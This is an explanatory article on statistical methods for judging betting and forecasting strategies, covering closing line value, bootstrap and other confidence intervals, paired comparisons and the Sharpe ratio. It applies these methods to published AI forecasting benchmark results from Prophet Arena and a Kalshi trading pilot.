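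*Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* gives the same two figures as typical for even-money bets. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an advantage of 5% equals 1.96 standard errors after about 16 bets instead of 1,540. Buchdahl, a betting analyst writing on the blog of a company that sells betting tools, suggests that 50 bets may be enough.

Comparing the entry price with the closing price, instead of the payout, reduces noise less if the price moves a lot before the close. If a market trades until the result is known, its last price is near zero or one dollar, so the comparison is as noisy as using the payout. For Kalshi markets that stay open during a match, an analyst would have to use the price just before the start.

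The method also replaces some of the noise with a possible bias, because it assumes that the closing price is right on average. Decent evidence supports this assumption in popular sports. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) simulated 56,435 football bets, of which 44.4% won, compared with 38.9% for a random strategy. The average closing odds across bookmakers closely predicted both rates. The strategy made 3.5% by betting selectively at individual bookmakers' closing odds, so an average across bookmakers is a safer yardstick than any single bookmaker's odds.

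Bookmakers' odds include a margin, which must be removed before the comparison can indicate profit. In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, the economist Karl Whelan sorted bets on 3,670 professional basketball games into ten groups by closing line value. Groups with higher closing line value generally had higher returns, but three of the five groups with positive values made no profit. The second-best group beat the closing odds by 5% but earned only 0.2%.

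Whelan correctly concludes that positive closing line value doesn't guarantee a profit, but his figures also support using the closing price as a benchmark. The bookmakers' margin was about 4.5%, so bets at odds 5% better than the close should return about 1.05 × 0.955, or 1.003, per unit staked. They actually returned 1.002.

Some studies suggest that closing odds are not always more accurate than earlier ones. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* examined 3,681 baseball games and found that, for weekend day games, the odds at the start were significantly less accurate than those 90 minutes earlier. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference in predictive value between opening and closing lines in American football, although large movements were rare. A study summarised in Alpha Architect's *value momentum sports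 betting* (2015) found price patterns consistent with overreaction. If prices overshoot before the close, closing line value overstates the true advantage of a bettor who bought ahead of the movement.

A bettor's own orders can also inflate closing line value, since a large purchase in a thin market may push the price up without making the event more likely. Conversely, Buchdahl points out that forecasters with original information will have a closing line value near zero if the market hasn't absorbed that information by the close, even though their bets are good. Prophet Arena's simulated bets cannot move prices, so a model would show a positive value only if real traders later moved the price toward its forecast.

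## How is a confidence interval for the average return computed?

An average return estimates what a strategy would earn in the long run, and a confidence interval gives a range around that estimate. Voráček and Orabona's *STaR-Bets* defines a 95% interval as the result of a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of hypothetical repetitions. If many bettors with the same expected return each placed 1,000 bets and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain that expected return.

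Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so the 95% does not apply to it. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people, including experienced researchers, often get this wrong. Another mistake, listed in *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, is to expect 95% of future estimates to fall inside an interval already observed. An average over the same number of new bets would land inside the old interval only about 83% of the time, because both averages contain noise.

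### The normal approximation

The quickest method takes the average return $\bar{R}$, the standard deviation $s$ of the individual returns and the number of bets $n$, and calculates

$$\bar{R} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the average of many independent results approximately follows. The five invented bets from earlier returned 5.00, 0, 0, 0 and 1.25, so their average is 1.25 and the standard error is 0.97. The interval runs from −0.65 to 3.15, but its lower end is impossible because a bet can't return less than 0.

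*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for AI benchmarks with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. That advice is reasonable for test scores between 0 and 1, but less so for betting returns, because a few payouts can be 20 or 50 times the stake.

### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap treats the observed bets as a stand-in for all the bets that the strategy might have made.

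1. Draw five returns at random from the five observed, putting each one back before the next draw. One such resample might be 0, 5.00, 0, 1.25 and 5.00.
2. Calculate the average of the resample, which is 2.25 in this case.
3. Repeat many times. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, suggest about 2,000 resamples for an interval, and Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, uses 10,000.
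4. Sort the averages and take the range that holds the middle 95%.

With only five bets, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, so we can compute the interval without simulation. The average is 0 in the 243 sequences where every draw is a losing bet, and 5 in the one sequence where every draw is the bet that returned 5.00. The middle 95% of the averages runs from 0 to 3.25, and this range is called the percentile interval.

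In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues use a different last step. They calculate the absolute difference between each resampled average and the observed average, then use the 95th percentile of these differences as the half-width $h$. The interval is $\bar{R} \pm h$. For the five bets, $h$ is 1.75 and the interval runs from −0.50 to 3.00, which again includes impossible values.

### Why a symmetric interval suits long shots poorly

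Yang and colleagues cite DiCiccio and Efron's survey for their method, but the survey is largely an argument against symmetric intervals. DiCiccio and Efron define an interval's shape as the distance from the estimate to the upper end divided by the distance to the lower end. The shape is always 1 for both the normal interval and Prophet Arena's, and DiCiccio and Efron consider this the normal interval's most serious error.

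If a bettor buys 100 contracts at 5 cents and five win, the average return is 1. The table compares six 95% intervals for this record.

| Method | Interval | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.14 to 1.86 | 1.0 |
| Prophet Arena's symmetric bootstrap | 0.20 to 1.80 | 1.0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.20 to 2.00 | 1.25 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.40 to 2.20 | 2.0 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.27 to 2.75 | 2.4 |
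| Clopper-Pearson | 0.33 to 2.26 | 1.9 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval is a useful benchmark for the bootstrap, but it applies only when every contract has the same price and so the same payout. It is computed directly from the probabilities of different numbers of wins, and its coverage is guaranteed to be at least the nominal level. The symmetric bootstrap interval has a much lower upper limit than the Clopper-Pearson interval, and its lower limit is also too low.

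BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It uses the same resampled averages as the percentile interval but reads off different percentiles. To replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, it calculates

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z}{1 - a\,(z_0+z)}\right)$$

with $z = -1.96$ for the lower end and $z = 1.96$ for the upper, where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard errors into a normal probability. The bias term $z_0$ depends on the share of resampled averages that fall below the observed one. The acceleration $a$ measures how quickly the standard error grows as the average grows. In this example $z_0$ is 0.065 (counting half of the ties as below) and $a$ is 0.069, so BCa uses the 5.4th and 99.2nd percentiles.

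The bootstrap-t instead replaces the 1.96. For each resample, it subtracts the observed average from the resampled average and divides the result by the resample's own standard error. In the example, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of this ratio are −4.0 and 1.66, so the interval extends from 1.66 standard errors below the observed average to 4.0 above it.

The interval is extended upward even when the record already contains some large wins because, as Hesterberg explains, there may still be too few of them. A bettor with fewer wins than expected has an average that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so the interval has to extend many standard errors above the average. A bettor with too many wins has an inflated standard error, so the interval already extends far enough below the average.

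Suppose the 100 contracts at 5 cents are fairly priced, so the true expected return is 1, which is break-even. With two wins, the 95% normal interval runs from −0.15 to 0.95, entirely below the true value. Two or fewer wins occur 11.8% of the time. The interval is too high if 12 or more contracts win, which happens only 0.4% of the time. The interval therefore contains the true value about 88% of the time instead of 95%, and almost every miss makes a break-even strategy look like a losing one.

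### How many bets make the simple intervals accurate

The ordinary t interval is the normal interval with a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96, to allow for uncertainty about the standard deviation. Hesterberg tested it and several other intervals on the exponential distribution, a standard example of right-skewed data, to find how many observations each needed before its miss rate on each side was between 2.25% and 2.75%, close to the intended 2.5%. The bootstrap-t needed 101 observations, the percentile interval 2,383 and the t interval 4,815.

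For the t interval, Hesterberg's formula puts the required number of observations at roughly $1{,}145\,\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the data are. A fair bet at price $q$ has a skewness of

$$\gamma = \frac{1-2q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The formula gives about 2,600 independent bets at 20 cents, 7,100 at 11 cents and 19,500 at 5 cents. These figures are rough because the formula assumes continuous data, whereas a bet has only two possible returns.

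The problem looks milder if one counts misses on both sides together. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, derives a formula for total coverage, which implies about 94.6% for 1,000 fair bets at 5 cents. But by Hesterberg's approximation for each side, about 3.6% of intervals lie entirely below the true value and about 1.4% entirely above it. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but they still matter when judging whether a strategy loses money, because that question concerns only one side.

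The plain t interval is sometimes more accurate than the bootstrap, and it had better coverage than two bootstrap intervals in the study of numerical integration that prompted Owen's work. The reason to use the bootstrap-t for betting records is skewness in the payoffs, and that reason is weak when most contracts cost around 50 cents.

### When no long shot wins

The bootstrap can only redraw results that have already occurred. Suppose someone places 100 fair bets at 2 cents. The chance that none of them wins is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. If none wins, every resample consists of 100 zeros, so the percentile interval and Prophet Arena's interval both run from 0 to 0, even though the true expected return is 1. The normal interval fails in the same way because the sample standard deviation is zero, and the bootstrap-t would have to divide by zero.

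The failure is harder to notice in a mixed record. If 900 fair bets at 50 cents, of which exactly half win, are added to the 100 losing bets at 2 cents, the average return is 0.90 and the apparent standard error is 0.031, which gives an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. That interval overstates the evidence that the strategy loses money. The actual standard error, including the 2-cent bets' chance of paying 50 dollars each, is 0.076, so the average is only 1.3 standard errors below 1.

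One remedy is a larger sample, since 500 fair bets at 2 cents would all lose only 0.004% of the time. Another is to estimate the noise from market prices instead of results. When all the contracts have the same price, the Clopper-Pearson interval also works. If 100 bets at 2 cents all lose, the interval for the probability of winning is 0 to 3.6%, which corresponds to an average return between 0 and 1.81.

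For mixed prices, some intervals require only a known upper limit on the return. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs them from imaginary bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets against a candidate value for the expected return, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it were correct, the gambler's chance of finishing with at least 40 dollars would be no more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so the value is ruled out if this happens. The gambler can bet that the true value is higher or that it is lower, and the candidate values that neither kind of bet rules out form a 95% interval.

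In the example of 100 losing bets at 2 cents, suppose the gambler stakes everything on each contract losing. If the true chance of a win is $m$, fair odds multiply the gambler's money by $1/(1-m)$ after each loss. After 100 losses the gambler has $(1-m)^{-100}$ dollars, which reaches 40 when $m$ is 3.6%. The upper limit on the return is again 1.81. A single win would have bankrupted this gambler, who must choose how to bet before knowing the results, so practical methods use more cautious bets and give wider intervals.

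These intervals are valid for any number of independent bets. They usually have no simple formula, as Shekhar and Ramdas note in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), so a computer has to find the endpoints. They can also be wide when the highest possible return is large. If the cheapest contract costs 2 cents, returns can reach 50. Hoeffding's inequality, an older method that uses only this limit, would give an interval of ±2.15 after 1,000 bets. The newer betting methods give narrower intervals because they adapt to the variance of the data. When Voráček and Orabona tested one on 100 draws from a strongly skewed distribution, the t interval was shorter but covered the true mean much less often than it should have.

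### Resampling whole events

All of these methods give wrong intervals if they treat related bets as independent. Suppose a forecaster makes the linked bets described earlier, Yes on one team and No on its opponent, on 20 matches. Every contract costs 50 cents, and the forecaster wins both bets on ten matches and loses both on the other ten. Resampling the 40 bets separately gives a standard error of about 0.16. Resampling the 20 matches, with both bets included each time a match is sampled, gives the correct figure of about 0.22.

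In the general procedure, the analyst draws events with replacement, as many as the record contains, and includes every bet from each event drawn. The analyst then divides the total payout by the number of bets in the resample, which varies between resamples if events have different numbers of bets. Repeated forecasts of the same question also stay together.

There is also a formula. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations from the average within each event before squaring them:

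$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{events}}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{bets in event}}(R_i-\bar{R})\Bigr)^2}.$$

When the bets in an event win and lose together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points from the ordinary formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

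Resampling events doesn't account for dependence between them. If many events depend on the same election's outcome, the analyst has to resample them as one group, which may leave too few groups for a reliable interval.

### Comparing two strategies

If the confidence intervals of two strategies don't overlap, their average returns almost certainly differ, but they may also differ when the intervals overlap.

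If two independent averages have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the averages are at least 3.92 standard errors apart. A direct test at the 5% level needs a gap of only 2.77 standard errors, so requiring that the intervals not overlap is stricter than the test. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals for samples from populations with the same mean overlapped about 99.5% of the time. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching a 5% test.

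The returns of two strategies that bet on the same markets are usually not independent, which makes the overlap rule even less suitable. Under Prophet Arena's betting rule, two forecasters on the same side of the price buy the same contract and get the same return, so their average returns can differ only because of markets where they take opposite sides.

Suppose strategies A and B each bet on 1,000 independent markets at 50 cents. They buy the same contract in 900 of them and win 440 of those bets. In the other 100, A wins 65 times and B wins 35 times.

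| | Average return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1.010 | 0.948 to 1.072 |
| Strategy B | 0.950 | 0.888 to 1.012 |
| A minus B, treated as independent | 0.060 | −0.028 to 0.148 |
| A minus B, paired by market | 0.060 | 0.021 to 0.099 |

The separate intervals for A and B overlap heavily, and both contain 1, so neither strategy is clearly profitable or unprofitable. But the paired interval for the difference in their returns excludes zero, which is good evidence that A is better than B. To calculate the paired interval with the bootstrap, the analyst subtracts B's return from A's in each market and resamples the differences. If the markets are grouped into events, the analyst resamples whole events and keeps both strategies' bets in each one.

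Pairing can widen the interval as well as narrow it. Miller expects models' scores on ordinary tests to be positively correlated, because most models find the same questions hard. Bettors can take opposite sides, so their returns can be negatively correlated. When contracts cost 50 cents, this happens if two strategies disagree in more than half of the markets. An interval that treats their returns as independent is then too narrow.

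Two models' intervals for forecast accuracy overlapped in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which tested models on about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved after the Claude models' assumed training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (interval 0.181 to 0.203). The paired interval for the difference of 0.009 still excluded zero, so the newer model was measurably worse on these questions.

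Prophet Arena publishes one interval per model and no paired differences between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a single error bar for each model is not enough, in general, to compare models. GPT-5 (High) returned 0.044 more than the market baseline, but we can't tell from the published intervals whether that gap is more than noise.

### Prophet Arena's intervals and the break-even level

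The published intervals do allow a comparison with 1, the break-even level before costs.

| Forecaster | Average return | 95% interval | Contains 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.982 ± 0.093 | 0.889 to 1.075 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.970 ± 0.104 | 0.866 to 1.074 | Yes |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.966 ± 0.124 | 0.842 to 1.090 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.963 ± 0.103 | 0.860 to 1.066 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.959 ± 0.109 | 0.850 to 1.068 | Yes |
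| GPT-5 (High) | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 0.901 to 0.985 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.909 ± 0.101 | 0.808 to 1.010 | Yes |
| Market baseline | 0.899 ± 0.043 | 0.856 to 0.942 | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 0.765 to 0.845 | No |

Taken at face value, the intervals mean that GPT-5 (High) would lose money in the long run, while o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 might lose money, break even or make a profit. Of the 23 models and variants, 16 have intervals entirely below 1 and none has an interval entirely above 1.

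The seven models whose intervals contain 1 have the seven widest intervals, and they include the five models with the highest average returns. Skewed payoffs tend to produce this pattern, because a few big wins raise both the average and the standard error. Differences in sample size could also contribute. Claude Opus 4.1's Brier score has an interval about three times as wide as most other models', which suggests that it made fewer forecasts. But o3's Brier interval is among the narrowest, so its wide interval on returns more likely comes from a few large payouts. Some of the narrow intervals below 1 may belong to models that happened to miss such payouts.

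The intervals may also be too narrow. Yang and colleagues resample scores "at either the event level or the market level", but don't specify which they used for the average return. Resampling events would allow for related bets, but resampling the 72,136 markets individually would treat their returns as independent. In that case, assuming events of equal size, accounting for a correlation of just 0.016 between returns in the same event would widen GPT-5 (High)'s interval enough to reach 1. A correlation of 0.1 would widen it to about 0.84 to 1.05.

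## What does the Sharpe ratio measure for bets on binary events?

The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average gain by the standard deviation of its returns, so a 5% gain from steady bets scores higher than a 5% gain from long shots. The economist William Sharpe introduced it in 1966 as the "reward-to-variability ratio" to compare mutual funds. He subtracted the return on a risk-free asset, such as a Treasury bill, from a fund's average return before dividing.

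In 1994 Sharpe revised the definition to allow any suitable benchmark. If $R_i$ is the strategy's return in period $i$ and $B_i$ is the benchmark's, the excess return is $D_i = R_i - B_i$, and the ratio is

$$S = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D},$$

the mean of the excess returns divided by their standard deviation. If the benchmark's return never changes, the two definitions agree, because subtracting a constant from every return leaves the standard deviation as it was.

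According to CFA Institute's *sharpe ratio and the information ratio*, Sharpe designed the ratio to measure the future reward an investor could expect for holding a risky asset instead of a safe one. A ratio calculated from past bets is only an estimate of that quantity and is subject to sampling error.

### The reference return

A bettor's safe alternative is to keep the money, which gives a gross return of 1. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues therefore subtract 1 from the gross return. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) omits the risk-free rate, on the grounds that sports betting has no risk-free investment. Omitting the rate from net returns is equivalent to subtracting 1 from gross returns.

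The reference can also be another strategy. Strategy A in the earlier comparison returned 1.010 on average over 1,000 bets at 50 cents, with a standard deviation of 1.00, so its ratio against not betting is 0.010. Its average excess return over strategy B on the same markets is 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so its ratio against B is 0.095.

### The ratio for a single bet

A dollar staked on Yes has an expected net return of $(p^*-q)/q$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}/q$. Dividing one by the other cancels the $q$ underneath:

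$$S = \frac{p^*-q}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}}.$$

The Sharpe ratio of a bet on a binary event is the edge divided by the standard deviation of the payout on one contract. For the Toronto FC bet at 11 cents, the ratio was 0.19/0.458, or 0.41, if o3-mini's 30% forecast was right, and zero if the market's 11% was right. Without costs, a No bet on the same market has the same ratio with the opposite sign.

The size of the stake doesn't appear in the formula because staking $k$ dollars instead of one multiplies both the expected gain and the standard deviation by $k$. Sharpe's notes, *Mutual Fund Performance Measures, Factor Models*, show this for investment positions in general. A bettor therefore can't raise the ratio by increasing every stake by the same factor.

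Changing the stakes relative to one another changes the Sharpe ratio. With a dollar on each of the five invented bets, the ratio was 0.25/2.17, or 0.115. With one contract on each, it was −0.108/0.60, or −0.18.

Three strategies that each expect a 5% gain before costs have very different ratios:

| Price of contract | True probability | Edge | Standard deviation of return on one dollar | Sharpe ratio per bet | Independent bets needed for significance |
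|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10.5% | 0.5 cents | 3.07 | 0.016 | 14,400 |
| 50 cents | 52.5% | 2.5 cents | 1.00 | 0.050 | 1,530 |
| 80 cents | 84% | 4 cents | 0.46 | 0.109 | 320 |

Expensive contracts don't always have the highest ratio. If all three strategies had an edge of 2.5 cents, the 10-cent contracts would have the highest ratio, at 0.076, compared with 0.050 at 50 cents and 0.066 at 80 cents.

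A common criticism of the Sharpe ratio, raised in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, is that the standard deviation penalises unusually large gains as well as unusually large losses. Suppose someone places 100 one-dollar bets at 50 cents a contract and wins 55 of them, for a ratio of 0.100, and then wins one more one-dollar bet. If the contracts in that last bet cost 5 cents each, it pays 20 dollars and the ratio rises to 0.135. If they cost 2 cents each, it pays 50 dollars but the ratio rises only to 0.118, even though the bettor made 30 dollars more.

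### From the ratio to the number of bets

A t-statistic measures how many standard errors an average lies from a reference value. For a test of independent bets against break-even, it is

$$t = \frac{\bar{R}-1}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,S.$$

Gundersen (2022) derives the same identity for investment returns in *The Sharpe Ratio*. The Sharpe ratio is therefore the t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of bets. The five invented bets have a t-statistic of 0.115 × √5, or 0.26, far below 1.96.

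Setting $t$ to 1.96 and solving for $n$ gives the number of bets at which the expected gain would just reach significance:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{S}\right)^2.$$

The last column of the table uses this formula. Halving the ratio quadruples the number of bets needed, so small costs can make an edge very hard to confirm. A fee of $f$ per contract changes the numerator of the single-bet ratio to $p^*-q-f$ and leaves the denominator the same. Kalshi's standard fee of 1.75 cents reduces the 50-cent strategy's edge from 2.5 cents to 0.75 cents and its ratio from 0.050 to 0.015. Confirming the remaining profit would take about 17,000 bets instead of 1,530.

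When bets are related, $n$ should be the equivalent number of independent bets.

### Ratios per bet, per day and per year

Investors usually calculate the Sharpe ratio from returns over fixed periods of time. O'Connor defines it in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* using returns over periods such as months, relative to the return on cash. A day's return on a betting account combines all the bets open that day, so the daily and per-bet ratios differ even for the same strategy.

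Over $T$ periods with independent returns, the expected gain grows in proportion to $T$ and the standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the Sharpe ratio for all $T$ periods is $\sqrt{T}$ times the ratio for one period. The 50-cent strategy has a ratio of 0.050 per bet. Placing ten equal, independent bets a day gives a daily ratio of 0.158, and multiplying by $\sqrt{365}$ gives an annual ratio of 3.0. Someone with the same skill who places only one bet a day has an annual ratio of 0.96.

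An annualised ratio therefore reflects how often someone bets as well as how good the bets are. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* puts the stock market's annualised ratio at 0.64. In theory, a frequent bettor with a 5% edge would easily beat that, if there were enough independent mispriced markets and fees didn't absorb the gain.

The number of periods in a year is also a convention. Stock analysts often use about 252 trading days, but Kalshi also trades on weekends, so 365 is the natural choice there. Annualizing the same daily ratio with 365 days instead of 252 gives a Sharpe ratio 20% higher.

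Multiplying by the square root is valid when returns in different periods are uncorrelated and have the same mean and standard deviation, and when gains add up instead of compounding. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, warns that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 is not generally correct. When returns are correlated, the variance of the yearly return also includes the covariances between periods, as Scientific Portfolio's *Robust Sharpe Ratio* explains. If the average and the variance stay constant over time, the correct multiplier is

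$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{T + 2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}(T-k)\,\rho_k}},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between returns $k$ periods apart. With no correlation, this reduces to $\sqrt{T}$. If consecutive days have a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day, the multiplier for a year is 15.6 instead of 19.1.

A betting account could easily have correlated daily returns. In a thin market, the price may take several days to adjust to news, so a good position gains a little each day.

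### The standard error of the ratio

For independent, normally distributed returns, the standard error of an estimated Sharpe ratio is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(S) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+S^2/2}{n}}.$$

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the average return, and $S^2/2$ comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation. Per-bet ratios are usually small, so the standard error is close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the contracts cost. After 1,000 bets it is about 0.03. The true ratio is half that for the 10-cent strategy and more than three times that for the 80-cent strategy.

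Betting returns are far from normal. A correction that *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* attributes to Mertens, among others, accounts for skewness, $\gamma_1$, and excess kurtosis, $\gamma_2$. Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from extreme results, and excess kurtosis is the amount above that of a normal distribution. The corrected formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}(S) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma_1 S+\frac{\gamma_2+2}{4}S^2}{n}}.$$

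For bets on contracts with the same price and true probability, $\gamma_2+2$ equals $\gamma_1^2$, so the expression under the root is a perfect square and the formula shrinks to

$$\mathrm{SE}(S) \approx \frac{\left|1-\gamma_1 S/2\right|}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The correction lowers the standard error of the 10-cent strategy by only 2%, but it matters more when the edge is large. A contract that costs 5 cents and wins 10% of the time has a Sharpe ratio of 0.167 and a skewness of 2.67, so the standard error is $0.78/\sqrt{n}$, well below the $1.01/\sqrt{n}$ that the normal formula gives. For a contract that costs 90 cents and wins 95% of the time, the skewness is −4.13 and the standard error is $1.47/\sqrt{n}$. The normal formula again gives $1.01/\sqrt{n}$, which makes the ratio estimated from a record of successful bets on favourites look much more certain than it is.

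*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists assuming normal returns among five common errors in analyses of the ratio, along with ignoring statistical significance and the required sample size. The ratio itself doesn't depend on that assumption. In a passage reproduced in Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio*, López de Prado and co-authors say that the ratio is still the expected excess return per unit of standard deviation when returns are skewed or correlated over time. But the standard deviation may then be a poor guide to the risk of a large loss.

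Volatility that comes in bursts, as it could for a portfolio of political contracts during election week, requires a further adjustment. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives this adjustment for a standard model of financial returns.

### The Kalshi pilot's ratio of 3.35

Gu and colleagues report an annualised Sharpe ratio of 3.35 from a live pilot in which the model Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Their 90% confidence interval is 0.90 to 6.12, which would be fairly strong evidence of a real gain.

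They annualised by multiplying the daily ratio by √365, or about 19.1, so the daily ratio was 3.35/19.1, or about 0.175. Over the 26-day record, the t-statistic is 0.175 × √26, or about 0.89. A strategy with no edge would do at least this well nearly one time in five. An annualised ratio equals the t-statistic only when the record covers exactly a year, and this one covers about 7% of a year.

The normal formula gives a standard error of 0.198 for the daily ratio, or 3.78 after annualising. The 90% interval is then

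$$3.35 \pm 1.645 \times 3.78,$$

or −2.9 to 9.6. This includes zero and is more than twice as wide as the published interval. To get an interval as narrow as the published one from the normal formula, the pilot would have had to run for about 147 days.

Gu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their interval in their discussion of the pilot or in its appendix. Skewed returns can't explain the difference under the corrected formula. The most skewed record possible over 26 days has one huge gain and 25 identical results, which gives a skewness of 4.8. Even then, the interval would run from −0.2 to 6.9.

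Measuring returns more often wouldn't help either. The agent traded every two hours, so measuring each period would give 312 returns instead of 26 daily ones. But if returns were uncorrelated, the ratio for each two-hour period would be smaller by a factor of √12, and the t-statistic would stay at 0.89. Strong reversals from day to day could make the average precise enough to distinguish from zero, but the correlation between consecutive days would have to be about −0.7. Multiplying the daily ratio by √365 to annualize it would then be wrong.

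The resampling method is a more plausible explanation. For their simulated bets, Gu and colleagues used a bootstrap that redraws whole events. Using it on the pilot could make the interval too narrow if positions in different events gained and lost value on the same days. A bootstrap that redraws long blocks of consecutive days could also make the interval too narrow, because each resample would repeat much of the original 26-day record. Gu and colleagues published the trading history, so other researchers can test both possibilities.

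The strategy may still have had an edge despite the wider interval. Gu and colleagues say they were testing whether their method could survive live trading, not trying to establish a statistically reliable profit. If the true daily Sharpe ratio were 0.175, the expected gain would reach 1.96 standard errors after about 125 days.

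## Does the Sharpe ratio give a steadier comparison?

Yang and colleagues added the Sharpe ratio to Prophet Arena because a few outsized payouts made the average returns very uncertain. They argue that dividing by volatility gives a more stable comparison of the models' economic performance. The ratio puts strategies with different risks on one scale, but luck affects it about as much as it affects the average return.

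### A common scale but little new information

Suppose that ten bettors with no edge each place 1,000 fairly priced bets, five of them on 5-cent contracts and five on 95-cent contracts. Luck moves the average returns of the 5-cent bettors about 19 times as much as those of the 95-cent bettors, so a 5-cent bettor has the highest average return about 95% of the time. A 5-cent bettor has the highest Sharpe ratio only about 40% of the time. Ranking by average return therefore tends to put long-shot bettors at both the top and the bottom, and ranking by Sharpe ratio largely removes this tendency.

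But the ratio adds almost no information about whether a strategy makes money. Dividing an uncertain gain by the standard deviation rescales both the gain and its standard error. The table shows this after 1,000 independent bets for the three strategies from the previous section, each with an expected gain of 5%.

| Price of contract | Expected gain | Standard error as share of gain | Sharpe ratio | Standard error as share of ratio |
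|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.05 | 194% | 0.016 | 190% |
| 50 cents | 0.05 | 63% | 0.050 | 63% |
| 80 cents | 0.05 | 29% | 0.109 | 32% |

Anyone who can't tell from the average return whether the 10-cent strategy is profitable can't tell from the Sharpe ratio either.

### The effect of a rare win

A single large payout can raise the Sharpe ratio only by a limited amount, because it raises the standard deviation as well as the average. Suppose a bettor wins 45 of 100 bets at 50 cents, for an average return of 0.90 and a Sharpe ratio of −0.10. The bettor then stakes a dollar on a 2-cent contract and collects 50 dollars. The average return rises to 1.39, but the ratio rises only to 0.08. Even a much larger payout on that last bet would have left the ratio below 1/√101, or about 0.10.

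This partly supports Yang and colleagues' claim, because one payout can't push the ratio to an extreme value. But the win still turned a losing record into a profitable one. The ratio always has the same sign as the average gain, so a lucky win that lifts the average return above 1 also makes the ratio positive.

For strategies that lose money on long shots, the Sharpe ratio is noisier than the average return. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, the Sharpe ratio of buying them is −0.117. Relative to its size, the ratio's standard error is 32% larger than that of the average return, using the formula corrected for skewed returns. When fewer long shots win than expected, the average return and the measured standard deviation both fall, and each change makes the ratio more negative. For a profitable long-shot strategy, the two changes partly cancel, so the ratio is somewhat steadier than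 the average return.

The ratio can also undervalue good strategies whose gains vary a lot. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, imagined stock analysts who always know which firms in an industry will do better than the others. Each analyst buys the better half, bets against the worse half, and never has a losing year. In US data from 1981 to 1999, the typical gain was about 64% a year. Yet the annual Sharpe ratios were only in single digits, and for some industries not much above 2.5, because the size of the gain varied from year to year. Discarding the best years would have raised the ratios. Auer and Marohn (2024), in *Computational dynamics of information ratios*, found that very high returns can also lower a fund's information ratio, a measure similar to the Sharpe ratio.

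### Prophet Arena's ratios

All 24 Sharpe ratios that Yang and colleagues published are negative because every average return is below 1. The table compares ten of these ratios with the average returns.

| Forecaster | Average return | Rank | Sharpe ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.959 | 5 | −0.0131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.876 | 17 | −0.0230 | 3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.966 | 3 | −0.0373 | 6 |
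| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.963 | 4 | −0.0381 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.970 | 2 | −0.0383 | 8 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 0.943 | 6 | −0.0435 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.982 | 1 | −0.0763 | 14 |
| Market baseline | 0.899 | 10 | −0.0897 | 18 |
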